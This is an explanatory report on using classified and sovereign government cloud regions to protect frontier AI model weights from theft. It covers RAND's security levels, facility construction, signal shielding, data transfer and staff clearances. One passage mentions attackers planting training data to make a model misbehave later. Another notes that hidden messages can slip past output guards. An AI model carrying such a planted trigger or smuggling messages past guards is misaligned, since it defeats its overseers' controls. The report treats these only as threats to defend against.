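# Classified and sovereign government cloud regions as precedents for secure hosting of frontier AI models

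## What are classified and sovereign cloud regions, and why compare them with hosting for AI models?

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial cloud company runs for a government, with official approval to hold Secret or Top Secret information. Amazon Web Services launched a region for American Top Secret work in 2014 and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified workloads. An air-gapped cloud has no connection to the internet. "Sovereign cloud" is a looser term for a cloud whose buyers want its location, staff, operation or ownership to stay under one country's control, whether or not the data are secret.

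Laboratories that build the most capable AI models seem to have a similar problem. A model's weights, its numerical parameters, fit on a small stack of disks, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), proposed five levels of security for these files. The highest level requires, among other things, protection equivalent to what the US government demands for its most closely held Top Secret intelligence. Cloud companies already run computing under those requirements, so a laboratory might be able to use their facilities instead of designing its own from scratch.

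The comparison is flawed throughout because classified regions protect a government's data on a supplier's machines, whereas a laboratory wants to protect its own property. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the US military's cloud rules. Under its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the government customer encrypts its stored data and keeps exclusive control of the keys, partly so that the cloud company's staff cannot read the data. A laboratory also owns its secret and may rent the machines, but its own employees are the insiders to worry about. Its model weights do not become government secrets merely because they are valuable, so the officials who accredit buildings for government information have no standing duty to accredit one for a laboratory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by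 letting the company's own security chief accredit the site and by replacing government clearances with company vetting.

### Model weights and their theft

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, so they contain the results of the laboratory's spending on data, computing time and better methods. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. The thief needs only chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The laboratory cannot monitor the copy, limit its use or recall it. According to RAND, at least one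 and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

The size of frontier model weights, which RAND assumed to be terabytes, helps the defender a little. Copying a two-terabyte model out takes about 27 minutes over a link of ten gigabits per second, but roughly half a year if hardware limits the link to one megabit per second. Security therefore depends on limiting how fast data can leave as well as on passwords, although RAND's experts disagreed strongly over whether such limits can work without severely disrupting legitimate use.

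RAND drew on interviews with about thirty specialists and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It then defined five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | A measure that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
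| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

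SL4 and SL5 differ partly in the attackers' effort. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. RAND was also more guarded about SL5. It said an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could only plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security community.

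These benchmarks are expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker. Others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Actual practice may also fall well short of the table. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said, without giving figures, that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, which falls short of SL2.

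### Secret, Top Secret and the Impact Levels

Under Executive Order 13526, American officials classify information by the harm to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which only people admitted to the particular compartment may see. RAND wants SL5 to match the Top Secret/SCI standard.

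The Defense Department has a separate scale for clouds. An Impact Level tells the manager of a military program what kind of information a given cloud service may hold, and DISA defines four:

- Impact Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control.
- Impact Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.
- Impact Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, including unclassified national security systems.
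- Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for classified information up to Secret.

The numbering has gaps because DISA once had six levels and dropped 1 and 3, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

Most of the physical difference lies between IL5 and IL6. A DISA rule from August 2025, reproduced on STIG Viewer (2025), requires IL6 clouds to run on dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for processing classified information. DISA also requires that these clouds serve only the Defense Department or the federal government, and that they either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. An AI lab therefore could not reach IL6 by buying a stricter setting on an ordinary commercial cloud.

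In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its IL6 and "Impact Level 7" (IL7) networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* does not define IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", but the German broadcaster DW reported that IL6 and IL7 handle information only up to Secret.

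The published rules do not settle the matter, because their scale stops at Level 6. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) leaves missions above Secret to other Defense Department policies. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", on clouds for information above Secret, but DISA removed it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016).

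IL7 is probably Pentagon shorthand for Top Secret networks, since on DW's account it would add nothing to IL6. The label is official in that the department uses it in its own announcements, but a company that advertises IL7 can't cite a public list of its controls. A laboratory that wants to know what a Top Secret cloud requires has to consult the intelligence community's rules instead. AWS says its newer Top Secret region is accredited under one of them, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, and does not mention an Impact Level.

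### What a region is and what an air gap does

A cloud company runs a separate copy of its services in each of its regions. An AWS region consists of several "Availability Zones", each made up of separate data centers with redundant power and networking, so that customers can keep working when one site fails. AWS's two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart for the same reason. This resilience is useful to intelligence agencies and the military, but frontier models also need a great many AI chips, and an AI lab cannot tell how many a facility has from the fact that it is called a region.

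An air gap blocks the usual remote attack, in which an intruder sends a malicious message or exploits an internet-facing server, then extracts data over the same connection. The intruder must instead reach the machines through a person, a portable device, a component that arrives already compromised, or the faint signals that equipment gives off. These routes are all realistic. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack vectors and included nearly all of the others because it found evidence of real use. The gap also makes work harder for the people inside, because software updates, security patches and new data have to come in on physical media or through a cross-domain solution, an approved device that checks data as they pass between networks of different classification.

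An "air-gapped" cloud can still be connected to other networks. Since an IL6 cloud may connect to Secret networks, the gap can lie between those networks and the internet, with many users and systems on the inner side. RAND's SL5 benchmark for stored weights is stricter, with a completely isolated network and rules that stop even authorized people from taking large amounts of data out of the room. An AI lab that moved into a classified region would still have to decide how far to trust the other users and systems there.

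### Classified against sovereign

A classified region is meant to keep out hostile states, whose agents will break the law to get in, while a sovereign cloud is mainly meant to protect against lawful foreign interference. A foreign court may order the provider to hand over data, or a foreign government may tell it to cut off service. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, American authorities can compel American providers to produce data they control even when the servers are abroad. Sovereign clouds usually address these risks through local ownership, local staff and locally held encryption keys. These measures change who can give orders to the operator, but they protect much less against break-ins or well-placed spies.

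The American rules contain both ideas. At Impact Levels 4 and 5, DISA requires that data stay under US jurisdiction and that administrators be US citizens, nationals or "US persons", a category that also covers permanent residents. These two levels hold only unclassified information and amount to a sovereign cloud for the American government. Impact Level 6 adds the approved facilities and the separation from ordinary networks.

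A single cloud can serve both purposes, and either may matter for model weights. An AI lab that fears theft by a foreign state needs the protections of a classified region, while a government worried about losing access to a model its ministries depend on has more use for a sovereign region.

### Four things that "hosting" can mean

RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use by the laboratory, serving the public over the internet, and deployment on the premises of another organization that runs the model independently. For a laboratory considering a move into a secure region, sorting the work by what has to go inside the region is more useful. This gives four kinds of hosting, in rising order of difficulty.

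1. Storing an encrypted copy. The region needs disks and guards but no AI chips, and after delivery almost nothing crosses its boundary. DISA's practice of customer-held keys carries over well here, because a thief who takes the disks without the keys cannot read them.

2. Serving users. To answer a question the model has to run, and on most current hardware its weights then sit unencrypted in the chips' memory, so encryption of stored files is no longer enough. Questions come in and answers go out all day. When the users are on the same classified network, as under the Pentagon's agreements of 2026, the region can do without the internet. Public customers need a model that they can reach online, and RAND treats that need as a serious obstacle to isolation. Answers also leak something in themselves, since a rival can train an imitation on enough of them.

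3. Fine-tuning and studying the model. Researchers give a finished model further training, or examine its internal workings to understand why it behaves as it does. Thiergart and colleagues count both among the tasks that require direct access to the weights. New research code has to come in, and any program that touches the weights is a possible way out for them. RAND's experts split over how many people should have such access at all. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others thought a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable.

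4. Training its successor. Now the region has to hold a very large cluster of chips, take in vast quantities of outside data and make room for much of the research staff. It also has to guard more than a file. An engineer can carry a model's architecture out in memory, as RAND pointed out, and in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* the researchers describe a laboratory's methods as scattered across source code, documents, messages and human expertise. A brief conversation can give some of them away.

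The ranking is based on the chips, people and transfers each kind of work requires, but it is not strict. A public service with millions of users may be harder to isolate than a fine-tuning project with a dozen staff.

Hosting one copy of a model securely does not protect the model as a whole. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of the weights as a separate attack route. If a laboratory puts a copy in a Top Secret region for government users but continues training and research in its ordinary data centers, a thief can try to steal the copies in those data centers instead.

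## What must the buildings and their network connections provide?

A laboratory that wants to hold even one copy of its weights to the Top Secret/SCI standard first needs a suitable room. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, writes the rules for such rooms. ODNI's directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which an official must accredit before its first use. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, sets out what the room must achieve. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information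 Facilities* (2020) gives methods and measurements.

A cloud for Secret information does not necessarily need a SCIF. Defense Department design criteria hosted by EverySpec, an online library of engineering standards, require one only for SCI. Contractors usually keep other Secret or Top Secret information in a simpler "open storage area", which the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) calls the most common kind of secure workspace. The SCIF rules matter here because RAND's SL5 benchmark refers to SCI.

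### Walls, doors and alarms

A SCIF's perimeter encloses it completely with walls, a floor, a ceiling, doors and windows. Builders extend the walls past any false ceiling or raised floor so that nobody can climb over or crawl under them. They then finish and paint the walls to their full height, because ODNI wants a break-in to leave visible evidence even in the hidden spaces above the false ceiling and below the raised floor. In a data hall, these spaces are often full of cables and moving air, which makes them harder to inspect.

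The walls are mostly made of ordinary building materials. The basic design from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center has three layers of plasterboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation in the cavity and sealant along the edges. A stronger version adds either half-inch plywood or a steel mesh fastened to the studs every six inches. Only a vault needs eight inches of reinforced concrete or quarter-inch steel plate. Floors and ceilings have to match the walls. An existing brick or concrete wall is acceptable if it is strong enough.

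Which wall a site needs depends largely on how it stores secret material when the staff go home. In "closed storage" they lock it all in approved safes, while in "open storage" it stays out. Running servers can't be put in a safe, so a data hall is in effect open storage. It needs the stronger wall unless staff work there around the clock or the accrediting official accepts a layer of protection outside the perimeter, for which a fence with a controlled gate can be enough. The specifications call this outer layer "security in depth" and require it abroad. Large data centers usually have fences and night shifts already, so the wall requirements should rarely delay a laboratory.

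Alarms must detect attempted and actual entry. Guards must respond within 15 minutes, or within five if the site uses open storage and has no outer layer of protection. The five-minute limit matches the stronger wall, which the specifications for foreign sites rate at five minutes of protection against forced entry. A thief who gets inside needs only seconds to pull a drive from a server. If the guards don't catch the thief on the way out, the data is protected only if the laboratory encrypted the drive.

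Each SCIF has one main entrance with an approved combination lock and deadbolt. An electronic system may control the door during working hours if it checks at least two things, such as a badge and a PIN, but it can't secure an empty room. Emergency exits can't be opened from outside, and their alarms stay on at all times. Windows must not open, and those less than 18 feet above the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry. Thiergart and colleagues' stricter SL5 draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires one and calls for interlocking double doors at every entry point so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person.

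ODNI requires acoustic protection only where people discuss SCI, so an accrediting official could presumably treat a noisy server hall as a non-discussion area and save money. Thiergart and colleagues still ask for soundproofing. Their draft is also meant to cover laboratories that want to protect research methods, and engineers might well discuss those methods beside the machines.

### When the room is a data hall

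The rules for ducts and cables reflect the needs of offices. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications require permanent steel bars or a grille on any duct opening larger than 96 square inches, unless one side measures less than six inches. Builders must also include a hatch for inspecting the bars. Metal pipes may need grounding or a non-conducting section, since metal can carry signals out of the room. Electrical power should enter at a single point. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not cross the SCIF without special approval.

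A data hall drawing tens of megawatts has trouble meeting several of these rules. Nearly all of its electricity turns into heat, so a 30-megawatt hall must remove as much heat as 15,000 two-kilowatt room heaters produce. That takes either very large air openings or a lot of pipework, and each opening through the perimeter needs treatment and inspection. A single entry point for power is also awkward, because data centers normally bring in power along separate routes so that one fault does not stop the whole site. The specifications use "should" for this rule, so an accrediting official can probably accept two entry points.

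A hall with four times the floor area has walls only about twice as long, so the walls cost less per server in a larger hall. The ceiling and floor have to meet the same standard as the walls, but they grow in step with the area, so their cost per server does not fall.

A large hall can still be accredited, and AWS has run Top Secret data centers since 2014. But no chapter of the 2020 specifications deals with data centers, so much would depend on the accrediting official's judgment. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 with additional rules for AI data centers. Until those rules exist, a laboratory planning a very large hall can't be sure in advance what an inspector will accept.

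### TEMPEST and protected cabling

Working computers give off faint radio waves and disturb the current in their power lines. A nearby spy with the right equipment can sometimes reconstruct information from these signals. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for the measures against it, such as metal foil in the walls, filters on power lines, and fiber-optic cable instead of copper. A government-certified specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends the measures it needs. ODNI advises builders to install any radio shielding during original construction because adding it later costs significantly more.

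The need for shielding also depends on distance. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires shielding where signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the area around the equipment that the operator controls or can search. A data center in the middle of a large fenced campus may therefore need less shielding than an office with a foreign company on the floor above.

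Sources disagree on how much shielding a new SCIF needs. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) told landlords that ODNI had overhauled ICD 705 that year and now required radio shielding in SCIF walls, ceilings and doors. Later sources do not support this. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives version 1.5.1 as the edition still in force, with a revision to come. Contractors were still expecting a new ICS 705-1 in March 2026, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where government and industry discuss security rules for contractors.

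The lawyers may have been thinking of a January 2025 memorandum. According to the Security Industry Association, the Director of National Intelligence used it to give all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705, including older ones that had kept their earlier accreditation. The government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans on May 4, 2026. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield thinks this leaves contractors without a uniform deadline, but it expects stricter rules to apply to existing SCIFs eventually.

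Practice varies as well. In NISPPAC (2024), a Northrop Grumman representative complained that the government had no common policy for applying ICD 705 and TEMPEST. In 2026, an industry member complained to NISPPAC instead that a risk assessment tool under development tended to rate every scenario "high risk", which would push companies into needless rebuilding. Contractors pay for the shielding, so they have an interest in making these complaints. Still, a laboratory would be wise to ask its own accrediting official about TEMPEST before it draws up plans.

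For model weights, the main danger from stray signals is probably the loss of encryption keys. A spy outside the building who could recover one bit per second would need a little over four minutes to get a 256-bit key, but about 500,000 years to get a two-terabyte model. The key is useful only with the encrypted weights, but a thief might get those from a stolen disk or a copied backup. Spies could also use stray signals to read researchers' screens.

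Thiergart and colleagues want radio shielding around the whole secure zone, conditioned power and no wireless devices. They also want shielded cabinets for the machines that process the protected models. An office needs power filters for perhaps a few dozen kilowatts, but a large data hall would need them for a thousand times as much. Each of its thousands of cabinets would also need openings for cooling and cables. Their draft includes no cost estimate.

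Cables that leave the secure room also need protection. A protected distribution system encloses them in hardened conduit or fits them with alarms that detect tampering. Government agencies use such systems mainly to carry unencrypted classified information across less secure areas. Thiergart and colleagues would require one for all traffic leaving the rooms that hold model weights, even when the traffic is encrypted.

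Nobody can enclose a cable between two cities in alarmed conduit, so for links between sites the SL5 draft calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would stop an attack by a leading state. If not, large transfers between sites would have to be made on encrypted disks. A laboratory could still store or serve a model in one building, but training a model across several sites might become impractical.

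### How updates and data get in

The simplest way to bring patches, software and data into an air-gapped region is to carry them in on a disk. Staff download the files on an ordinary network, check the supplier's digital signature, scan the files for malicious code and copy them to the disk. Someone carries it inside, where other staff check it again before anything runs. The method is slow but easy to understand. Its weak points are the disk and the person carrying it, and the signature check won't detect tampering that happened before the supplier signed the software.

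A one-way link, often called a data diode, removes the need for a courier. In a typical design, a fiber-optic cable has a transmitter at the outer end and only a receiver at the inner end, so data physically cannot travel back. This suits a steady inflow of patches or training data. But the inner machine can't confirm what it has received, so the sender has to repeat data or add error correction. A diode pointing inward also doesn't stop harmful files from entering.

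Traffic in both directions requires a cross-domain solution. This device ends the connection from one network, inspects the contents under fixed rules, and passes approved data to the other. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes this as a pipeline in which each function adds confidence in the data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The strictest devices, known as high-assurance guards, are hard to buy. In a text reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, the American standards agency NIST notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack these guards' capabilities.

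Cross-domain checks work best on data with a rigid format, such as a map coordinate or a sensor reading, because a guard can reject anything that doesn't fit. A chatbot's answer can be any text, so a guard can limit its length and block obvious program code but can't reliably detect a hidden message. If the users are outside the air gap, limiting how much text can leave therefore protects more than inspecting it.

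Training data poses the opposite difficulty because it is much harder to check than to move. Ten trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 40 terabytes, which fit on a few large disks. But an attacker may have planted passages in the text that teach the model to misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing at least a sample of what the software flags. They concede that the best detection methods available would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

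The SL5 draft has similar rules for code. Developers must test and sign every program before it enters the isolated zone that holds the weights, and they may not write or edit code interactively there. A company serving a finished model could probably work under these rules, but researchers who change their code many times a day would find them much more disruptive. The draft gives researchers a second, less restricted part of the air-gapped network for experiments that do not involve the weights.

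### Who accredits the building

The head of an American intelligence agency has the power to accredit a SCIF and may delegate it to a named accrediting official. Under ODNI's directive a different person must decide on waivers, so the official who wants a building approved can't also excuse its faults. The official takes part from the beginning:

1. An accrediting official agrees to sponsor the project. ODNI requires this before any planning, and a company cannot supply the sponsor itself.
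2. The official and the company's site security manager assess the threats, including who occupies the neighboring buildings. The company may submit a checklist at this stage to get the concept approved.
3. The manager writes a construction security plan, which covers who may enter the site and how workers handle the drawings. The official must approve it before the company awards a building contract. The TEMPEST specialist reviews the design, and the official approves the final version before work starts.
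4. American companies build the SCIF, normally with US citizens or permanent residents. The site security manager carries out inspections and reports any departure from the plan within three business days.
5. The company documents the finished room in a detailed checklist. The official reviews it, accredits the SCIF and records it in a central register.

Building abroad takes more work. Cleared Americans have to do the finishing, such as closing up and painting the walls, and they need higher clearances where the local threat is greater. Trained technicians watch any uncleared workers. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes secure storage for everything that goes into the room, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers".

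ODNI's *ICS 705-2* requires other intelligence agencies to accept a SCIF accredited without waivers. The government can still inspect suppliers' facilities after accreditation, and stage mock attacks on them, at times and places of its choosing under the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract.

The need for a sponsor is a bigger obstacle for a laboratory than any construction rule. Officials sponsor SCIFs for agency work, and a laboratory guarding its own property isn't doing any. It could seek a sponsor by selling a service to an agency, or it could accredit its own building, as the SL5 draft allows. Self-accreditation would avoid the wait for government accreditation, but agencies would have no duty to accept the result.

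### Time and cost

Published estimates put the whole process at one to two years, but they do not clearly separate construction from waiting. Stolley and colleagues wrote that accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. An industry member gave NISPPAC the same range in March 2026 and complained that the wait was delaying production. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer.

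These figures are consistent only if much of the accreditation happens during construction, which is plausible because the official approves plans from the start. They come from lawyers, contractors and a property firm, not from government auditors, and they describe SCIFs in general, most of which are probably offices. A large data hall could easily take longer to build, though the wait for accreditation may depend more on the official's workload than on the size of the room.

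Faster routes exist, with limits:

- A temporary secure working area needs no special construction, but users may handle SCI there for less than 40 hours a month and may not store any. It would do for meetings about a model but not for hosting one.
- Prefabricated rooms and containers can shorten construction. They still need accreditation, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that makers' claims of compliance "may not be accurate".
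- Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas by following government procedures, as NISPPAC's minutes record. This removes a wait for classified information outside SCI, though only for companies already in the government's security program.
- Renting space that is already accredited avoids most of the delay, if the space has enough power and cooling for AI chips.

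According to the Security Industry Association's article, a SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space. That ratio probably overstates the increase for an AI data center, because most of the cost there is chips and electrical equipment, and very little is plasterboard. Shielding and power filters are the items most likely to be expensive at that scale.

Converting a data hall already in use may be the worst option. Stolley and colleagues warn that bringing an existing space up to the new standards can cost more than rebuilding it completely, and that tenants have to move out during the work. An office can borrow rooms elsewhere for a year, but a laboratory would have to switch off or relocate its chips and would lose their computing time until the hall reopened.

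## Who may run such a region, and how long does it take to clear them?

To hold classified information, a company needs a facility clearance as well as an accredited building, and everyone who works with the information needs a personal clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most clearances of both kinds.

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. The term confuses newcomers because it sounds like it refers to a building's physical security. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, recommends replacing it with "entity clearance" in its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026).

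Under the terms of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, a supplier must hold an interim or final Top Secret facility clearance when it wins the contract, and its staff must have interim or final personal clearances when work starts. A company that has never done classified work therefore can't wait until it wins the contract to get cleared.

### Clearing the company

A company can't apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for a particular piece of classified work. MITRE found that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or don't understand how. A laboratory might find it easier to become a subcontractor to a cloud company that already runs classified regions.

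DCSA then clears the company's key managers, normally including its senior executive and security officer. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, says the company has until day 45, counting weekends and holidays, to submit the managers' security forms and fingerprints. Many companies fail earlier because of paperwork; in March 2023, DCSA was rejecting 53% of sponsorship packages and 70% of companies' initial packages, according to the same job board's *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is testing software that helps companies prepare better applications, but ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that the software does not replace any part of DCSA's process.

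DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must disclose its foreign shareholders, debts, income and agreements on a standard form. An industry member told NISPPAC in March 2026 that one question, about agreements with foreign persons, was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination. If DCSA finds a problem, the company must agree to measures that keep the foreign owners away from classified work, such as outside directors on its board. MITRE found that review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more and some agreements wait years for final approval.

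There seems to be no official average for the whole clearance process, and MITRE's evidence comes mostly from contractors, who have reason to complain. MITRE collected its data from 105 organizations. It says the study reflects the experience of 6,734 companies because it also counts the 6,629 represented by security providers and industry councils among the 105.

A frontier laboratory could easily be among the slow cases, because several have taken money from foreign sovereign wealth funds and the large ones sell worldwide. But a minority investor without a board seat is easier to deal with than a foreign parent company, and a laboratory can start collecting the information before it has a sponsor.

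### Who may work inside

Under the Department of Defense contract, the clearance a person needs depends on their task. Staff who support Secret cloud services need a Secret clearance, based on a Tier 3 investigation, which mainly checks criminal, credit and government records. Staff who support Top Secret services need a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. This requires a Tier 5 investigation, in which investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The company's contract managers need the higher clearance too.

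The contract calls for a new investigation every ten years for Secret clearances and every six for Top Secret. In practice, continuous automated record checks have largely replaced these repeat investigations, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reforms.

Everyone who works on the contract must be a US citizen unless its separate cybersecurity plan provides otherwise. That exception probably matters mainly for unclassified services, where DISA also accepts permanent residents. Federal rules reserve security clearances for citizens. An agency can occasionally give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to particular information, but nothing classified above Secret.

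This rule could exclude much of a laboratory's research staff. No laboratory appears to publish its employees' citizenship, so the best available evidence is indirect. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that about 37% of top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, and conference authors are not the same group as laboratory staff. Even so, a laboratory that could clear nearly all its researchers would be unusual.

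### How long a personal clearance takes

A first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average and a Secret clearance 197, according to the newest figures reported by ClearanceJobs, which cover all contractor cases. Older figures are lower partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases, as do the contractor averages in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) covers the whole government, including many military recruits, whose cases lower the average. The lowest figures, from the council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), cover only the investigation.

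| What the average covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases, newest figures | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractors, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90%, early 2026 | 44 days | 57 days |

A laboratory should base its plans on the first row, because its employees would apply as contractors and it would have to wait for the slow cases as well as the fast ones.

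More than half the wait for a Top Secret clearance now comes after the investigation. ClearanceJobs gives 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate it and 126 for adjudication, when an official decides based on the findings. DCSA told NISPPAC in March 2026 that as it worked through a backlog of investigations, the finished cases piled up with adjudicators, who then had 3,000 Tier 5 and 9,000 Tier 3 cases waiting. DCSA also says that AI has cut background checks "from months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). If that speeds up only the checks, most of the wait will remain. New cases are also arriving quickly. The Performance Accountability Council reports that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

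DCSA does not publish how widely clearance times vary. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) says applicants can't tell whether most people finish near the average or whether a few very long cases pull it up. A rough estimate from the contractor figures is that the slowest tenth of Top Secret cases average about 390 days and the slowest tenth of Secret cases about 570. This assumes that nothing else changed between the two sets of figures, which come from different quarters, so the real numbers could differ a good deal. Foreign ties can make a case take far longer, and naturalized researchers with families abroad are likely to have them.

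A defense official told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, so the main difficulty for a laboratory with citizens to put forward is the wait.

### Interim clearances

An interim clearance lets some applicants start work sooner, after a form that raises no concerns, a fingerprint check and a few quick record searches, while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers start on a preliminary decision of this kind, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and the count includes many low-risk government jobs with no access to classified information. ClearanceJobs notes that DCSA could publish the share of contractors who get interim clearances and how long they wait for them, but does not.

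Interim clearances help least in the most secure regions. The Department of Defense contract generally accepts them but requires a completed and favorably decided Tier 5 investigation for access to SCI. Even in a Secret region, some staff need to handle the government's encryption equipment and keys, which an interim Secret clearance normally doesn't cover. DCSA can also withdraw an interim clearance at any time if the investigation turns up a problem.

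Even a final Top Secret clearance doesn't automatically give anyone access to SCI. A government customer must nominate the person, and contractors told NISPPAC that the military services had failed for over a year to fix this slow process. A pilot program in the Department of the Air Force cut processing times by 60% to 80%, which suggests that much of the delay is avoidable.

People who already hold clearances are much quicker to bring in. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to two days to approve the transfer of an already vetted worker within the Defense Department. A laboratory that needs staff quickly might do best to hire cleared engineers or borrow them from its cloud supplier. It would probably find many who can run servers but few who can train a frontier model.

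### A laboratory that needs 300 people inside

Suppose a laboratory wants 300 of its existing staff to work in a Top Secret region. The following assumptions are illustrative:

- 180 of the 300 are US citizens. The other 120 can't get clearances.
- 20 of the citizens already hold Top Secret clearances with SCI access, which they can transfer within weeks.
- The company has its facility clearance and submits applications for the other 160 citizens on the first day.
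- None of the 160 gets a clearance within three months, a quarter do within six, and 90% do within twelve. This spread is a guess, but it fits an average of about eight months.

After three months only the 20 can enter. Another 40 have their clearances after six months, making 60, and the total after a year is 164. The table compares this with three other cases. Its figures for the Secret region are based on the assumption that 120 of the 160 applicants get interim clearances within three months, and that 10 of the remaining 40 get in by six months and 30 by twelve.

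| Case | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret region, 180 citizens | 20 | 60 | 164 |
| Top Secret region, all 300 are citizens | 20 | 90 | 272 |
| Secret region that accepts interim clearances, 180 citizens | 140 | 150 | 170 |
| Top Secret region, 180 citizens, but the company first waits 40 weeks for its foreign-ownership review | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Waiting longer would not help the laboratory in the first case, because the total can never pass 180. It would have to hire citizens, move some of the work outside the region or persuade the government to change the rule. The last case is the worst for the first year, because individual applications can't start until the company has its own clearance. A laboratory that may want this option later should therefore seek the facility clearance well before it needs the building.

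Delays on this scale also affect government employers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) needs no company clearance and has no foreign owners, yet it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

The number of people matters most in the example. If the region only serves a finished model, the cloud company's cleared staff can do most of the work, and 20 people from the laboratory may be plenty. Training a new model inside the region would require far more of the research staff, so the citizenship rule would cause the most difficulty there.

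### Private vetting instead of clearances

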